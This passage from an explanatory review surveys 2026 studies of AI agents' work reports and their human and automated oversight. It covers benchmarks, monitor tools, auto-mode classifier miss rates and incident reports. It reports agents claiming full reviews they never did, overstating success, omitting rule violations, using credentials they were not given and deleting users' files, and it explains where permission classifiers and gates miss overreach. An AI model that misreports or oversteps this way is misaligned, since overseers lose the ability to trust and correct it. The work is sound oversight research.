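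Under a lenient standard, a file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it, whether by opening the file or searching it. An AI judge then compared the agent's account with the list of files the agent had read.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
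| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading account, either by claiming a full review or by not saying that its review was incomplete. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

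In the most extreme case, a run on the proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 files, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the three faulty proofs.

In another run, an agent using GPT-5.6-terra had to decide whether payment software was ready for release. It truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But compiling a module doesn't show the agent what is in it, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. It missed two of the four defects. Even a user with good reason to look for a gap would have had trouble telling from the agent's statement that it had left modules unread.

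The agents that admitted gaps in their reviews missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hardest to find. But their users knew the review was incomplete. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap. Someone could then assign the remaining proofs to another reviewer.

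Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models with and without a requirement to share the work among several agents. Sharing the work raised the proportion of incomplete reviews with misleading accounts from 80.7% to 93.8%, but it cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 in 600 runs. Misleading accounts therefore fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%. On balance, users would be better off, although an incomplete review would be harder to recognise.

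These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding partly because smaller collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. When they ran the AI judge eight times on each incomplete run, it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

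### Reports that overstate success

A benchmark needs a fixed list of files to count as read or unread, but everyday work rarely has one. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead looked for false or unsupported claims in SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They started with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some in more than one category.

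| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Naming one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Reporting that a new fix was in a pull request that had already merged |

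In the "Done" case, an agent made a false claim after doing a lot of real work. A user wanted it to update a pull request that came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it uploaded the branch to the main project instead of the fork, so the pull request did not change. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. After a second upload also failed to change the pull request, the agent found the fork and sent the work there.

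The 69.3% covers claims that a user had noticed and an agent had admitted. Overstated success may be easier to notice than a faulty explanation, because the user can try the feature and see that it doesn't work. The figure also doesn't show how common such claims are, so Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against their logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37.2%.

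Sorting out a challenged claim took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under six minutes. These figures cover only claims that somebody caught. A later developer or agent may build on an uncaught claim without going back to the log.

### Which omissions change a decision?

Someone could accept all these findings about false claims and still object to measuring omission, because every summary leaves things out. A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log.

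The objection is right about the raw percentage. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 web tasks and found that a person needed only about a quarter of the agent's steps to verify its answer. The rest were dead ends, failed attempts and routine navigation, and a report would be better without them.

A more useful test is whether the user would have done something different had they known what the report left out. "Cleaned up 14 old branches" contains no false statement, but it fails this test because it leaves out that the branches were on the shared server. The user didn't need to know that the agent listed the branches twice.

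*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule, such as by making a payment without a required signature. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents that broke it had almost always seen it first, yet their final reports often did not disclose the violation. For example, a report that said only "Paid the invoice" would be true but would omit the missing signature, which is what an accountant would most need to know.

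The reason for an action can matter as much as the action. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested project instruction files that steer agents towards writing insecure code. Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out certain safety checks because of an instruction in the file, and warned that bad input could still cause a fault. Agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models rarely named the file to the user, although they sometimes called it an attack in their private reasoning. A reviewer who didn't know about the file might take the missing checks for an oversight, or not notice them, instead of questioning the instruction.

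Each of these disclosures would fit in a sentence, so brevity doesn't justify leaving them out. Agents can make such disclosures reliably. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents tasks in which a test contradicted the specification, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the contradiction in 238 of 240 episodes. However, they never cheated, and reporting a problem in the task is probably easier than admitting one's own misconduct.

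Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure cannot make this distinction, because it weights a routine search the same as a deletion. About 0.3% of the actions in their sessions (1,148) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The study does not say what share of these actions appeared in the agents' reports, which would be more useful to a supervisor than the overall omission rate.

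Developers could also make omissions worse by accident. Yang and colleagues warn that training that penalises only false claims favours agents that leave things out. They propose comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports about the same work, and scoring each report separately from the work.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Several research groups want each claim in a report to link to the part of the record that supports it. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer start from a final claim, find the table or chart behind it, and open the commands that produced that table or chart.

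*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sets out what each kind of claim has to cite. The table applies a similar approach to made-up example claims about the branches and a related coding job.

| Claim | What it should link to |
|---|---|
| "Deleted 14 branches" | The delete command and the state of the server afterwards |
| "Checked for recent work before deleting" | Two log entries, in that order |
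| "Did not touch the main branch" | The whole log, since no single entry can show that something never happened |
| "All tests pass" | A test run that came after the last edit |

The last claim is about an outcome, as were 32% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted. Linking it to the edit would show only that the agent changed something. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that an outcome claim should link to the action that verified the outcome, and that software could mark any outcome claim that lacks this link. Such software would have marked the claim "All tests pass" from the agent that searched its test files.

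The marks might appear often. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 working sessions with coding agents and estimates that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items that agents listed as complete after editing, 57.8% had no check between the edit and that update. Much of the unchecked work may be fine, but with the marks, the user would at least know that nobody had tested it.

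A link can also lead to real evidence that doesn't prove the report's claim. The agent that reported "Done" could have linked to 225 passing tests and a successful upload, and its report would have looked better supported than most. Software would have had to compare the upload's destination with the pull request's source to expose the error.

Numbers in an agent's report are easy to check against what it did, because a computer can search for them. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller one. Software that connects the claim to the log can flag the mismatch.

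When an agent reports a number without proper support, that number is often still somewhere in its files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from research papers written by agents. They estimate that about four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measurement or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, when the baseline had achieved that score. A check that only searched for a number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

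Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter check that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. When it certified a number, it was right 92% of the time. But it certified only 23% of numbers, and most of the rest were properly supported. A reviewer can use a tool like this to identify claims that need no further attention. If it marked all other claims as suspect, the reviewer would soon learn to ignore the marks.

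An AI model can check a wider range of claims. Yang and colleagues' detector, which reads a report together with the log that preceded it, caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Software could run such a check before the user sees the report, and the agent could then correct the text or do the missing work.

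In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, 14 people who had links from an agent's answer to the relevant web pages verified it in 130 seconds instead of 168, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

All these methods start from the claims in a report, so they cannot find actions the report leaves out. An agent that deleted 14 branches and also emailed a customer could link its sentence about the branches to the right command and omit the email. To find the email, software would have to start from the log, list the actions that nobody can undo or that affect anyone outside the project, and check whether each one appears in the report.

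## Can a person given the record find the error?

A user who doubts a report can open the record behind it. Dhanorkar and Passi found that developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it live and review its work afterwards. The record contains much that the report leaves out, so a careful reader should in principle be able to find a mistake. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether people do.

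### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience of agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which people and agents plan together. Its users see a "trace", which is partly a log and partly a report because it combines screenshots of the browser with the agent's descriptions of its actions.

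In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting a website's tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer.

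The agent's most common mistake on the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened six times. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted default assumptions like this one as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

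Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. A total based on a plausible guess does not seem odd. Reading the trace could also mislead them. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

### Three ways to condense a trace

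For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation display justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
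- The Specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

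People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. They had asked themselves whether they would have done the task in a similar way. But a sensible method can give a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. A good way to answer the aquarium question is to look up the ticket prices, add them up and compare the total with the cost of a pass, but this fails if the agent guesses one of the prices. A flowchart makes the method easy to follow, but a box labelled "look up prices" may not show that one of them was a guess.

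Other participants took the presence of evidence as proof. One accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Some didn't open all the screenshots attached to a claim but believed they had checked it thoroughly.

People also used the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve this. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. The Specification showed the least of the process, and its users went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart users and twice for Citation display users. On average, participants liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking an answer.

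### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a display that added the Specification to the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, left it uncertain or contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

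The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that measures with different units can be compared:

g = J × (average with new display − average with ordinary trace) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the ordinary trace. Since s is about 61.7 seconds and J is about 0.97, g is 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7, or −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

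| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when they caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when they missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence starts at 0.01.

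The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, both from accepting right answers rather than catching wrong ones. Participants accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and all 24 with the new display. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of answer fit together only if participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

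The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers added the marks by hand from the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. This was a fair test because software that relied on the agent's account would make the same mistake.

Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so people at work may catch fewer than 13 in 24.

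### Code that passed its checks

A program is easier to check than a web search because the user can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions. It contained a silent error, which the supplied checks did not detect, in two others. The checks failed for the remaining two, and a comment explained what was wrong.

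Participants had a full list of requirements. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a silent error as when they fixed it, and it did not track the difficulty of the task. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no detection rate for them. A high rate would mean little, because participants could not move on until the checks passed. The paper also gives no separate confidence ratings for visible failures or correct code.

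| What the function had to do | Silent error | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Report the status of each machine | Used the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
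| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Add up each member's bill | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

### Why generic checks missed the errors

Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the supplied checks, such as trying an example or questioning the agent. The cases ended as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone.
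- In 23, the participant made only generic checks.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one.
- In 5, the participant's test exposed the error, but they didn't recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it.
- In 28, the participant fixed it.

The billing function should return a total of zero for a member who pays a charge and then gets a full refund, but the faulty code ignored the refund. Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge would check a real requirement but miss the error, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To expose the error, the participant had to test a charge with an equal refund or spot the mistake in the code.

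A generic check therefore tends to repeat cases that already work. Checks are more useful when the reviewer starts from a requirement and considers how the code could violate it. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether capital letters mattered, ran that test, and found the error.

People fixed more silent errors after they saw how their solutions to the first three functions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but in the second round more of those checks addressed the right requirement, and people interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Users who never learn what they missed would not benefit from this feedback, and their confidence would give them little reason to seek it.

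A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a weak result.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 when they didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore reward the less successful ones.

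These were short functions with planted errors and complete written requirements. Real projects are much larger, so errors are harder to find, but project owners also know more about what they want.

### Noticing a bad action while it can still be stopped

A user who watches the agent live has a chance to stop it, but must still recognise the mistake. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies in a study of 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

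The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct one they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's success at intervening as much once such an action had appeared.

Planning can improve the work without improving people's judgement of it, as with the currency task in the experiment by He and colleagues. A user who has approved a plan limited to their laptop may still not recognise a command that deletes data from the server.

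Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended on whether they saw that a risky moment called for their judgement, as well as on which controls they had. A stop button is of little use during a deletion that looks like routine tidying. No strategy was best on all of the participants' own ratings. The strategies differed most clearly in how much participants trusted the agent, and those differences depended on the context.

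### Software that selects what to check

If people have trouble picking out the decisions that matter, software could do it for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI models, acting as monitors, identify decisions a user should verify and point to the evidence for them. It has three tests of 100 examples each.

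SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can notice choices that nobody specified. The researchers deleted several requirements from a description of some software but left the software unchanged, so the monitor has to find the choices in the software that the description no longer covers. One such choice, a rule for scoring unanswered questions, can reverse a ranking of AI models. The agent's assumption about where the aquarium visitors lived was also an unspecified choice.

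In SilentSwap, a monitor has to find where software departs from what somebody specified. The researchers made five changes to each piece of software so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. Participants in the Python study had a similar task, since they had to find the ignored refunds.

FeedbackTrace takes real coding sessions from SWE-chat and cuts each one off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor has to identify that decision without seeing the objection.

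Sun and colleagues also developed a way to organise the record for the monitor, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a session, it works in four steps:

1. Software divides the record into pieces, such as a paragraph from the agent or an action with its result, and notes where each came from.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to the same activity into a "behaviour", which consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent told the user.
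3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and links related groups.
4. The monitor reads the organised record alongside the requirements and decides what the user should verify.

The first three steps follow fixed rules and use no AI model. For program code, the software groups the pieces by condition, operation and result instead. In the branch example, the method would put the request to "clean up old branches", the delete command with the server's name in it, and the report "Cleaned up 14 old branches" next to each other. In the original log, dozens of other entries might separate them.

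The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for the eight models the researchers tested. The first score in each cell is for the original material and the second is for the organised version.

| Test | Identifying the decision or change | Locating the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

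The method helped the monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60. The same gap appeared among the programmers who ran a test that exposed an error but did not realise what the result meant.

Monitors also did worse on longer records, where people most need help. For three of the models tested on FeedbackTrace, monitors given the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Organising the record added about 11 percentage points for the longest third. FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user had objected to, so it can't measure how well monitors find errors that users miss.

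The researchers then added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, a test of an online service had passed because the agent reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Five selected cases cannot show how often the method would work or how often it would raise false alarms.

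Nobody has yet tested whether people catch more errors with this method. The green ticks call for caution, because a user who sees three flagged decisions may assume that everything else is fine.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines whether a supervisor who can explain a failure afterwards could also have prevented it. The supervisors in the study are all AI models, so the results do not directly show how well people would do.

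The agents in the study worked in a simulated online shop, on tasks such as paying compensation for late deliveries or handling a product recall. The simulation can return to any earlier state, so the researchers could test a diagnosis by applying it. A model read the whole record of a failed run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. The software restored the shop to its state just before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent then continued alone. The researchers repeated this five times.

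An agent might also succeed on a second attempt by luck. The researchers therefore ran a placebo, in which the agent's original action was repeated at the same step, and subtracted its success rate:

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

A diagnosis that is one step off can make the outcome worse. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five with the original, for a repair score of 80 points (100 − 20). Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund and in none with the changed one, for a score of −60.

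Across 62 failed runs, the 13 models averaged between 32 and 51 points, and the differences were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair.

In the live version, a supervisor followed each run as it happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could make only one replacement per run. The supervisor did not know how the run would end, and the researchers included 25 successful runs to measure false alarms. Four models did both versions of the task on the same 62 failures.

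| Model | Repair after the failure | Repair by live intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 successful ones, so the gap did not come from overlooking failing runs. But it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. When it diagnosed the failure afterwards, it placed the correction where the mistake was.

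DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did almost as well as the best live supervisor. If that holds elsewhere, checking every irreversible action with a model could be fairly cheap. But all 62 failures came from small models in a single simulated shop, and 41 of them came from one agent.

A person reading the record of a finished run is in much the same position as the models that diagnosed failures, except that those models knew the run had failed. When an error is silent, nobody has told the user there is anything to find, and in the studies with people, participants most often went wrong in judging whether there was an error at all. Canale and Soulis could also return the shop to its state before the mistake, but an email sent by a real shop can't be taken back.

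## Do limits hold, and can harm be undone?

People miss errors both when they answer prompts and when they check finished work. The lasting harm therefore depends heavily on whether automatic limits stop the errors people miss, and on how much of the remaining damage someone can repair.

### How often auto mode was wrong

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published its classifier's error rates on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak confidential data. The table shows the results for the classifier's quick first stage alone and with its slower reasoning stage.

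| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the quick stage would have blocked. Most of these are harmless, so releasing them reduces wrongful blocks to about one in 250 ordinary actions, from one in 12. But some are dangerous, and releasing those raised the number of missed overreaching actions to about nine of the 52.

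With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may be better or worse at catching that kind.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

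Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. It reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%.

### Why the session figures are not a fair comparison

Auto mode looks better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real work. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

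Users decided which sessions used auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. People who kept manual approval may have worked on different systems or done riskier work. Those who chose auto mode may have been more careful in other ways, or given the agent longer and harder jobs. These differences could make auto mode look better or worse than it is.

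Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead, because the harmful share depends on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 sessions in each mode contain serious harm and the safety systems flag all of them. They also flag 150 harmless manual sessions and 390 harmless auto sessions, perhaps because an attempt that auto mode blocked can still look alarming. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 10/160 (6.3%) for manual approval and 10/400 (2.5%) for auto mode. These percentages are almost the same as Anthropic's, even though both modes did equal harm.

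The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. The figures are still evidence against the idea that auto mode is obviously more dangerous than clicking to approve actions. Measuring how much safer it is would require randomly assigning modes and counting harm in all sessions.

### Requests that leave the scope open

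Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April. They wrote 128 requests that, like "clean up old branches", made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with what the user had actually authorised.

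Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of all 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without calling the classifier. The classifier examined the other 160, where it missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

If every edit that went too far counts as a miss, the two miss rates imply that unchecked edits made up about 36% of all overreaching actions, since (81.0 − 70.3) / (100 − 70.3) = 0.36. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on the actions it checked would have missed over a third of all overreaching actions. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where agents often edited a file to do what they would normally have done with a command. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the overreaching actions in those tasks.

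Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Real requests are probably rarely this ambiguous. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so the rates may have improved. But leaving project edits unchecked makes sense only for harm that can wait for a review. If a live system reads an edited settings file immediately, restoring the old version later won't undo what the system did in between.

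### Written rules and enforced ones

Many teams set limits by writing them in a file for the agent to read. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared this with a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests without using an AI model. Dhuri tested three coding agents, with their usual permission prompts off, on tasks that could lead them to break a limit, for example by taking a destructive shortcut or following an instruction planted in a file.

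Agents tried to cross a line in 5 of 90 runs that had the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests they made. Agents crossed a line four times in 60 other runs, which had no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, most of the runs designed to test the rules file alone also had the gate, so the study can't show how effective written rules are without a gate.

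The rules may have had some effect. One agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, found an access credential that it had not been given for the task. It used the credential in all five runs without the rules file. With the file, it tried to use it once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

The rules also caused a new problem. One told agents to protect certain operations against accidental repetition, while another told them to do exactly what the task asked. Codex applied the protection more widely than the tasks required, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents in that part of the study read the same file, but their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A team can't easily predict how an agent will interpret such rules.

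Agents can also ignore an instruction or lose it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an instruction. Sometimes it had acknowledged the instruction and gone ahead anyway, and one agent wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory when the software shortened a long session. A better model wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't have the instruction either.

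Enforced limits also failed. Weak or badly fitting guardrails were a factor in 147 of the 290 reports. Some blocked a command by name but allowed another that could do the same thing. Others blocked so much legitimate work that users turned them off. Dhuri's gate worked better partly because he had designed the forbidden requests himself and could list every one.

### Fixed checks before an action

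Software can catch some simple mistakes without judging anyone's intentions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested three checks on 9,930 commands, 1,986 of them valid. The checks were whether the command was correctly written, whether the program it named existed, and whether that program had the options given in the command. Together they caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Excluding one ambiguous kind of option from the checks reduced false alarms to 7.0% and let no more errors through. A check typically took under three milliseconds.

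The false-alarm rate matters because most commands that agents write are probably valid. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 are invalid. At 7.0%, the checks would flag about 19 invalid commands and 69 valid ones, so almost four out of five alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore lets only the first two checks block a command, since they caught half of the errors and produced no false alarms. A problem with an option produces a warning instead.

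Althoubi also tested edits to code. An agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but if somebody has added a line near the top, the edit overwrites the wrong lines without an error message. A shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of the files edited this way. Edits that quote the text to be replaced are safer, because the software can refuse them when it finds no clear match. With strict matching, the software applied a wrong edit without an error message once in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for looser matching.

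Althoubi created the errors artificially, and every command and edit in the study that came from a real model was valid, so the results don't show how many of an agent's own mistakes the checks would catch. The checks also can't detect whether a valid action is harmful. The command that deleted the remote branches was correctly written, named a real program and used real options, so it would have passed all three checks.

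### What happened to people's files

Some harm will therefore get past any set of limits, so it matters how much of it people can repair. The reports that Zhong and colleagues studied date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 207 of them describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. The table leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files (44%), deleted them (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
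| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), recognised the harm and apologised (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%), never (8%) |
| Could anyone recover what was lost? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), not fully or not at all (40%) |

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, where version control usually keeps no copies.

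These figures come from people who noticed a problem and thought it worth reporting. People are more likely to post on a public forum about a permanent loss than about a file they restored in a minute, so 40% is probably too high for file damage in general. The 83% is probably also too high, because users can't report a missing file they never discover.

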